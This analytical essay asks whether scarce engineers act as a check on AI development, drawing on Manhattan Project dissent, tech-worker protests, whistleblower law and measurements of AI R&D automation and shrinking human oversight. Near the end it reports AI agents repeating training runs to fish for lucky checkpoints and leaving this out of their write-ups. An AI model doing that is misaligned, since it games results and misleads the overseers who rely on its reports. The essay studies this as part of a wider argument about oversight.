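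This fits the pattern of the laser and of Britain's bomb, in which people who had worked on the original helped to build the copy but couldn't supply everything. The project also lacked parts, especially mirrors as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML, so we can't attribute the whole delay to missing skill. If a shortage of skill does hold back chipmaking for years, it slows AI by limiting the supply of computing power. The skilled people still have little chance to see how that computing power is used, because an engineer who adjusts a mirror in Shenzhen or Veldhoven learns nothing about the models that will run on the chips.

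## Have experts with scarce skills acted as a check?

Even engineers whom a company badly needs have leverage over it only if they notice a problem, object to it, have a way to act on their objection, and are hard to replace before the work is finished. Scientists and engineers have objected to their employers' plans fairly often, but their scarcity has rarely decided the outcome. In the clearest case where it did, staff at an AI company used that leverage to bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed.

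### Noticing a problem

The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would build one first. In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said over dinner at the house where Rotblat was living that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat calls this "a disagreeable shock" in *Rotblat Account*. By the end of the year, it was clear that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he asked to leave.

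Rotblat's skill got him into Los Alamos, but a dinner guest told him what the bomb might be for. Most of the staff had no such source. Groves told workers only what their jobs required, and many did not know they were making a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

Google's engineers have also had difficulty finding out how the military uses their work. Protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, began when Google's part in it became public in March 2018 (The Intercept, 2019). In 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". A researcher at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, said that many colleagues didn't know about the deal and that staff could not see how the military would use their work (Nolan,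 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

Premise 3 is therefore less convincing for dangers that come from how a customer uses a model, because even someone who reads the model's answers all day won't learn the terms of a contract from them.

### Deciding to object

Rotblat later tried to explain why so few colleagues left with him. Most often, they said they were curious whether their calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought even these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

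People can also believe their work is dangerous and carry on with it. A researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Some who stay may think they can make AI safer, or that a rival would do the same work with less care.

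If objectors are rare, a large staff is more likely to include one. Suppose that each of *n* people would object with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The chance that everyone stays silent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one objection is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is 2%, the chance of at least one objector is about 87% among 100 people and 10% among 5. On these assumptions, a company that replaced 95 of its 100 engineers with AI would probably have no objector left.

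The 2% is only an illustration, and the assumption that people decide independently is unrealistic. Companies tend to hire people who agree with their aims, pay them partly in shares, and give each person a small part of the work. The table shows how much two of these factors matter.

| Assumption | At least one objection among 100 people | Among 5 people |
|---|---|---|
| Each person objects independently, with a 2% chance | 87% | 10% |
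| In one company out of ten, each person has a 20% chance of objecting; in the rest, nobody would | 10% | 7% |
| Each person has a 2% chance of objecting, but only a one-in-ten chance of seeing the problem | 18% | 1% |

In the second row, the average person is still 2% likely to object, but people in the same company tend to be similar in their willingness to object. Cutting the staff from 100 to 5 then makes little difference, because most companies had no potential objectors to begin with. In the third row, the company divides its work as Groves did, and probably no one would object even with a staff of 100.

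Shared attitudes make large protests more likely. If each of 100 people independently had a 2% chance of objecting, the chance of ten or more objecting would be less than one in ten thousand. Under the assumption in the second row, it would be about one in ten. A refusal usually needs many people at once, though one witness may be enough to expose a problem.

### Getting a hearing

In June 1945, seven Manhattan Project scientists led by James Franck recommended that the United States not use the bomb against Japan (*Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2020). They proposed demonstrating it in an uninhabited place first. Franck took their report to Washington to give to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, but an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away. The physicist Arthur Compton attached a note criticising the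 report for ignoring the lives the bomb would probably save. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw either document. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the report, remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the group (*The Franck Report*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017).

Leo Szilard, the chief physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote a petition to President Truman. His first version asked Truman not to use the bomb at all at that stage of the war, and 59 people signed it (Szilard, in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*). He then softened it in the hope of getting more signatures. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman to publish the terms of surrender and give Japan a chance to accept them before using the bomb. Szilard and 69 others signed it in Chicago, and another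 67 signed at the Oak Ridge site before the military stopped it from circulating there.

Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels and didn't forward it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman received it. Officials later sorted the Chicago signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, infers that the officials were planning reprisals. Most of the signers did not continue in weapons work, some because they couldn't get a security clearance and others because they no longer wanted to.

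Rotblat was allowed to leave, but he couldn't tell his colleagues why. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Their chief conceded that the file was worthless but still imposed the ban. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland, so his example couldn't encourage anyone else to leave.

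AI researchers can usually speak more freely, but they may lose a lot by doing so. The San Francisco Public Press reports that William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, told a Senate committee that departing staff would lose all their shares in the company unless they promised not to criticise it. Companies can also make it harder for staff to find one another. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, says the company afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

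### What whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects some employees of large AI developers from retaliation if they report serious risks. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with requiring a secure reporting channel and workplace notices of employees' rights. But legislators narrowed it shortly before passing it, so it covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Programmers who write kernels or rescue failing training runs, the kind of experts premise 3 is about, would probably not qualify. The law also leaves out contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

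The San Francisco Public Press also finds the list of reportable problems narrow. By its reading, employees are protected if someone has already been injured or died, if the company has broken the law, or if they foresee a catastrophe that would kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the law, defended the limits, saying that wider protection could encourage people to use it unfairly against companies and that the sponsors took trade secrets seriously.

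New York relies on an older and broader state law, which protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, favours such wording because it covers a danger however it arises. Federal law may also protect staff of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

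Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025, but it had not become law by July 2026. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job, if they told Congress, a regulator or a suitable superior about a danger. An employer who retaliated might have to reinstate them and pay double their lost wages.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but point out several gaps. The bill doesn't mention shares, which may be worth far more to a senior engineer than wages, and it doesn't stop an employer from threatening someone's visa. Outside researchers who test a company's models would have no protection against that company. The bill also wouldn't protect someone who went to the press or who refused an order they reasonably believed to be unlawful.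 It would therefore make it safer for people to report what they have seen, but do less for those who want to withhold work.

### Being hard to replace

Rotblat was one physicist among thousands, and losing him didn't stop the Manhattan Project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, and the project tested a bomb less than seven months later.

Szilard's petition came too late for the signers' skills to give them much leverage. It is dated 17 July 1945, the day after the test, when the army already had a working bomb. Twenty of the 70 Chicago signers were junior scientists or research assistants, and several others worked in biology or health. The designers at Los Alamos would have been harder to replace, but the petition never gained support there. Edward Teller had meant to collect signatures, but Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, talked him out of it. The signers also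 hadn't threatened to stop work. They relied on their arguments and numbers, which the officials handling the petition could ignore.

AI researchers who resign with a public warning are in much the same position as Rotblat, except that they can explain why they left. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. Both companies released more capable models within months. Any influence such researchers have comes mainly from publicity. Four months after leaving OpenAI, Saunders and twelve others signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI, and that September he testified to the Senate.

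The protest against Project Maven had a clearer result. About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the project and a dozen resigned (Castelino (2018), *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). In June 2018, Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. However, it planned to keep working until the contract ended in March 2019, and it didn't rule out other military AI work (The Intercept (2018)).

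Publicity and the number of staff protesting probably mattered more here than their scarce skills. Google could easily survive a dozen departures, and the Pentagon could turn to the other technology giants that had wanted the contract. But the staff had also warned in their letter, quoted in Discover's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*, that the project could damage Google's "ability to compete for talent". If Google's managers took that seriously, they were responding to scarcity before many people had left. The protest also helped to produce a planned safeguard, Google's published pledge not to develop AI for weapons, though Google withdrew it in February 2025.

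Google's staff had less success in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies not to let the government use their models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. When news of Google's Pentagon deal leaked, close to 600 employees signed a letter against it, and the total later reached about 1,000, but Google went ahead with the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the research scientist Alex Turner describes spending two months trying to prevent it.

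Laura Nolan says layoffs have weakened the staff and that companies think AI may be able to replace engineers. The DeepMind researcher also said that protests were harder to organise because automation was reducing the number of staff. It is hard to know how much of the difference these changes explain, because fewer people signed than in 2018 and several competitors had accepted similar terms. The staff may also have had less to withhold, because Google had already built Gemini, a general-purpose model that the Pentagon could use even if some of its makers left.

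OpenAI's staff won a partial concession over a similar contract. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led the company's hardware and robotics work, resigned over it. Other employees protested, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The customers may have influenced him as much as the employees did.

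Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms as a company, a much larger refusal than any employee could make. The Pentagon had agreements with several other suppliers, and told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months.

### The OpenAI letter of 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on a Friday in November 2023. About 500 employees initially signed a letter telling the board to resign and reinstate him, and more than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon (Engadget, *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, 2023). By the end of that day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). Altman was chief executive again within a week of his dismissal (Hetzner, 2023).

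This protest met all four conditions. The staff knew what had happened, nearly all of them objected, and they could leave because Microsoft had promised them all jobs. If they had carried out their threat, 23 employees would have remained at OpenAI, which could hardly have hired and trained replacements before its competitors overtook it. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* notes that investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so the staff may not have succeeded alone.

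The employees used their threat against the directors responsible for supervising the company, not to stop dangerous work. They proposed to continue that work at Microsoft. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* quotes them telling the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". The directors may have handled the dismissal badly, and the employees may have been right about them, but scarce expertise still defeated a designed safeguard in this case.

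In July 2026, a much larger group of AI workers asked for a means of slowing development, but made no threats. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures at launch, all from employees of companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026)). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

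Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so it was not much of a revolt. Yet 267 of the first signers withheld their names, according to a copy of the list posted online (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signers argued that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). If they are right, even a strike that closed one company might only let its rivals move ahead. Staff would have to withhold work at several companies at once, or persuade governments to act.

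### Experts who push projects forward

Szilard had helped start the project he later tried to restrain. In 1939 he wrote the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that encouraged the United States to begin work on an atomic bomb. Franck's group admitted in the *Franck Report* (1945) that it might seem strange for scientists to start work on a weapon and then hesitate to use it. They explained that they had started because they feared Germany would build one.

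Not all the experts who understood the bomb wanted restraint. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), four leading physicists, including Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised the government that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also had much better access to officials than Szilard did.

The same expert can argue both for slowing AI development and for continuing it quickly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed "Pacing the Frontier" and has said he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quotes Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, which is "the need to build defensive systems".

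Experts spend far more hours advancing projects than restraining them. How often they do each is hard to compare, because resignations get more news coverage than ordinary work. Experts could still act as a check, since someone who helps with a hundred harmless projects could refuse a dangerous one. But employers have good reason to prefer experts who are unlikely to refuse, and the experts who founded a project may be the most committed to it.

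Experts who can stop a project have power that nobody elected or appointed them to use. They could use it to prevent a disaster, but also to raise their pay, protect a leader they like or block something the public wants. Compton and colleagues wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems that atomic power raised. OpenAI's employees could reply that they had only threatened to quit, which people are generally free to do, and that nearly all 770 of them had agreed.

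That reply gets weaker as the group gets smaller. If five people were essential and AI did everyone else's work, those five could make the same threat without persuading anyone else. They would have more power than any five of the employees who signed in 2023, and fewer people at the company might disagree with them. Reporting a danger to a regulator raises less of this problem than refusing to work, because the regulator decides what to do about the danger.

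## How far AI has taken over the skilled engineering work

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. These figures don't settle premise 4, that AI is taking over the steps that need scarce know-how, because much of any company's code is routine, and engineers who no longer write the code can still decide what to build and notice when it goes wrong.

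Evidence about particular skills is more useful. AI companies collected most of it on their own models. They know the work better than any outsider, but they also have a commercial reason to make their models look advanced.

### Writing code and making it faster

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests several possible reasons in a July note. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same job. It may also greatly speed up work on minor programs that nobody would otherwise have written and that are worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Some researchers may simply enjoy making programs this way.

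A better test of skill measures how well the code works. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives that model code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

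The 52-fold speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so real training runs won't speed up that much. Comparing the AI with a person is more informative, since both start from the same code. But the comparison only covers what a person can do in a working day, and an expert with a month might get much further.

The task resembles kernel tuning, in which a machine can make many quick attempts and time each one to find the best. OpenAI's agents do much worse at a related job, writing the code that serves finished models to users. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI put their success rate at 25%. Such code has to answer many requests at once and work with the company's other software, so an agent probably has more ways to fail and fewer quick tests to learn from. An AI that can beat a specialist at a well-defined optimisation problem may still need a specialist to fit the result into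 a large system.

### Watching runs and fixing clusters

The OPT-175B engineers spent two months restarting their training run and improvising repairs to keep it going. Such work is now among the things agents do best, at least at OpenAI, which estimates that they succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks. This figure doesn't separate missed faults, which can waste weeks of computing, from false alarms, which may waste an hour of somebody's time. Most monitoring is also uneventful, so an agent could do well on average and still be little help with a problem like Marin's, where several standard remedies failed.

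Anthropic's evidence on harder problems comes from its engineers' sessions with Claude. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, compared with about 26% half a year earlier. Diagnosing the crashing training jobs was one such task. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if the user had not needed to correct the agent. An AI judge may miss mistakes that the user also missed.

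AI also does work that skilled people never had time for. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were a real benefit, but they didn't replace four years of an engineer's work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

AI agents are reducing the demand for specialists. In *The work now within reach*, OpenAI writes that its teams use agents for infrastructure problems "that once required specialist support", and that its researchers now post fewer questions to an internal help channel. A company whose agents can answer such questions is less likely to be delayed when one specialist is away.

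### How much agents do alone

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Its agents' total running time had exceeded the time its people worked only since June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* puts the figure at 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, including time from agents started by other agents. This measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. An agent that spends a night on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that spends the night finding a serious bug.

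Spending has also grown quickly. In August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day by November.

In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. According to the November report, the share of tasks that agents finished without any help rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI estimated how long a person would need for each task. For the September figures, it also used an AI system to judge success and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If difficult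 tasks more often end uncertainly, leaving out those sessions would make the agents look better than they are.

Outsiders have found the same trend on their own tests. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Claude Opus 3 managed about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours two years later. For Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, because it was running out of long enough tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) confirms in an update from November that such abilities are also getting harder to measure.

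OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing, while technical help and run monitoring also grew noticeably. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the output. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities, but it is weak evidence, because a plan usually takes far fewer words than the code to carry it out.

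### Is development getting faster?

Agents could do most of the tasks without speeding up AI development much, if the remaining tasks are the slow ones. METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, putting in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, headcount, AI use and test scores. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

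METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One of METR's measures was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many tests. Progress on AECI since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

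METR's estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4-fold when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for this guess, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025.

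Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, with the stated purpose of removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on the judgement of evaluators who saw the data and had some independence.

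Anthropic's own public estimate had been slightly lower, with its August risk report putting the gain to its research from AI at less than a doubling. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

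According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), Google DeepMind also attributes recent advances in its Gemini models to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. Radar Digital also reports that agents already control part of the computing power the company uses to develop its next models. This doesn't show whether the company's progress has sped up. If good ideas get harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI, so AI can contribute a lot even when models improve no faster than before.

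### Why the brake can bind harder before it goes

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and people are essential for 20 of them. If AI does the other 80 weeks' work a hundred times as fast, the project still takes just under 21 weeks. More generally, if a share *s* of the work needs people and the rest runs *k* times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic applies it to its own organisation, where human code review has become a bottleneck. The table shows what happens to the 100-week project as AI first gets faster and then takes over the people's share of the work.

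| Share that needs people (s) | Speed of the rest (k) | Length of project | Overall speed-up | Part of that time that depends on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 100 weeks | 1 | 20% |
| 20% | 4 | 40 weeks | 2.5 | 50% |
| 20% | 100 | 20.8 weeks | 4.8 | 96% |
| 5% | 100 | 6 weeks | 16.8 | 84% |
| 0% | 100 | 1 week | 100 | 0% |

An expert's five-week illness lengthens the project by 5% in the first row and by 24% in the third. The project is much shorter by the third row, but almost all of the remaining time depends on people, so each of them can delay it by a larger proportion, whether by falling ill or by refusing to work.

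Then the brake can disappear quickly. Reducing the people's share from 20% to 5% multiplies the project's speed by about three and a half. Reducing it from 5% to zero multiplies the speed by about another six, although AI takes over much less additional work. A company in the fourth row therefore has a strong incentive to automate the last 5%, and little warning from its earlier progress of how large the speedup will be.

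Real projects don't fit the formula exactly, because companies can do several things at once, and engineers who no longer write routine code can help with the work that still needs people, if they have the skill for it. Nobody has published a good estimate of *s* for a frontier developer. Still, OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, as the formula implies.

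Computing power may limit progress before people do. Suppose that 30 of the original 100 weeks go to training runs and experiments that AI can't shorten, 20 need people, and AI does the other 50 weeks' work a hundred times as fast. The project then takes 50.5 weeks. Automating the people's part at the same speed would cut that only to 30.7 weeks. Without the computing limit, it would cut the project from 20.8 weeks to one. A shortage of chips would still delay development in that case, but it wouldn't keep people involved who could witness the work or refuse to do it.

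An episode at OpenAI in August suggests chips are already scarce. The company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing it gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week. Researchers quickly shifted chips to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. If a lack of people or ideas had been the main constraint, more of those chips would probably have stood idle. But the data cover only one week and one kind of training.

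Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so it is hard to know how much weight the finding deserves.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' work, AI has to speed up researchers by far more than it speeds up progress. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

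Models improve because developers use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each accounted for half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 times reasonable, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

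Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which gives

rate of improvement in methods = √(labour × computing for experiments)

With the same chips, labour has to increase ninefold for methods to improve three times as fast. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 times as fast therefore implies 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises the estimate to about 10 times for today, as if each researcher worked ten times as fast, because faster work uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

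Other forecasters think a smaller gain would be enough. METR's July note offers a guess that progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calculates that a fourfold increase in the speed of labour would make progress 1.75 times as fast. When it was published in April, its author thought labour had actually sped up only about 1.55 times. The median answer in Anthropic's March survey of 130 research staff had been 4 times, which Anthropic considered somewhat too high.

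Surveys that ask people how much more productive AI makes them aren't very reliable. METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey at Anthropic for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research showing that people judge their productivity with AI badly. So if a survey reports a 12-fold gain and a calculation gives a 10-fold gain, their rough agreement is only weak evidence for either figure.

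Cotra's formula and Amdahl's law also give different forecasts. In Cotra's formula, a hundredfold increase in labour makes methods improve ten times as fast, even with no extra chips. Under Amdahl's law, no amount of labour can make the example project with 30 weeks of computing more than about 3.3 times as fast. Which is closer to the truth depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments. An agent that finds a bug before a run starts saves the cost of the run, but nobody could have worked out from first principles that Marin would need QK-Norm.

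### Research judgement

Researchers often say that their remaining advantage is research taste, a sense of which problems matter, which results to believe and when to give up on an approach. If AI can't acquire it, people will keep this part of the work however well agents write code.

Anthropic has tested how well models choose the next step in an open-ended investigation, which is one part of this work. From sessions between January and March 2026, the company picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point, asked each what it would do next, and had another copy of Claude compare the suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, made a better suggestion than the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

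Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher could have done better. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the judge would prefer the suggestions of a model with these scores about 42% of the time. The judge also had information about how the session turned out. This helped it identify the researcher's mistakes, but it had no such information about the model's suggestion, because nobody tried it.

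Anthropic has also given agents a whole project, which was to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

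*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that produced a much less impressive result. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip and were told to invent a new way to train a model further after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper describing that method or could look it up. Sol apparently copied older methods, and it achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch AI adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

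Both agents repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them. People therefore had to check every result. When agents exaggerate their findings, they increase the need for someone who can tell which results to believe.

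The models may have lacked the skill to execute a good idea, as well as taste. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out during the study, seemed to have learned the human method in training, but neither could fully carry it out. Astra used part of it and got the best score of any model, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and stopped after several failed experiments.

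Epoch AI's test covered only one training method, though, and newer models have since come out. On an internal test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, scores rose from 54.8% for Mythos Preview to 62.8% for an unreleased model (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

Anthropic gives two reasons to think a lack of judgement won't hold AI back for long. The first is that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while new ideas as important as the design behind today's language models arrive years apart. The second is that AI systems may learn judgement just as they learned to explain why a joke is funny, after failing at it for a time. Anthropic also concedes that more computing and data may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

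Choosing the next step in a project will probably be automated well before choosing which problem to work on. A company has records of thousands of next steps and can often see within hours whether one helped, so a model has plenty to learn from. The company makes far fewer decisions about which problem to spend a year on, and it rarely finds out what would have happened if it had chosen another.

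A company might let AI choose which experiments to run before AI can do so as well as a person. When computing power is plentiful, agents can try a hundred mediocre ideas and keep the one that works. A shortage of chips could keep human judgement valuable for longer, because each bad idea would use computing power that could have gone to a better one, and a researcher who can reject most bad ideas in advance would save much of it.

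## What people stop seeing when machines do the work

An engineer who can't work out why a program keeps crashing may ask a colleague on another team. The colleague will ask what the program does, which data it reads and how many chips it uses, and may learn a good deal about the project. If the engineer asks an AI agent instead, the program may get fixed sooner, but no colleague learns about the project by helping.

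Premise 5 is that whatever replaces skilled people doesn't provide the delay, sight and refusal that they did. Companies and researchers have begun to publish evidence relevant to sight, on who still asks whom for help and who still reads the code.

### Fewer requests for help

Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours, where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that attendance had fallen that year and that one team had stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. Researchers were also asking fewer questions in an internal help channel, and as far as OpenAI knew, those questions had not moved to another channel run by people.

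OpenAI describes this as progress because troubleshooting had been a bottleneck. The Anthropic employee who missed the mutual awareness that came from small favours regretted losing contact with colleagues, and called each request to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". Neither company describes the change as a loss of oversight, so that interpretation is an inference from what people usually reveal when they ask for help.

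The strength of this inference depends on how much the requests revealed. Asking how to get more disk space reveals almost nothing about a project, while asking why a model has stopped refusing dangerous requests reveals a lot. Agents probably took over the routine questions first, and OpenAI doesn't break down the decline by topic. Researchers may also still hear about each other's projects in meetings. But everyone who follows a support channel can read the questions posted there, and office-hour staff see problems from many projects. These people might notice that three teams have run into the same odd fault when none of the teams knows that the others have it.

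The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that automating AI development will mean "necessarily less and less human oversight", a conclusion the companies leave out. "Necessarily" is too strong, because agents also save time and produce records that people could use to oversee the work more closely.

### How oversight can grow and still fall behind

The oversight gap, as Chan and colleagues use the term, depends on how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets. They also track oversight capacity, which is how much oversight a company could provide with its expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. A company may provide less than it could because oversight costs money or people neglect it.

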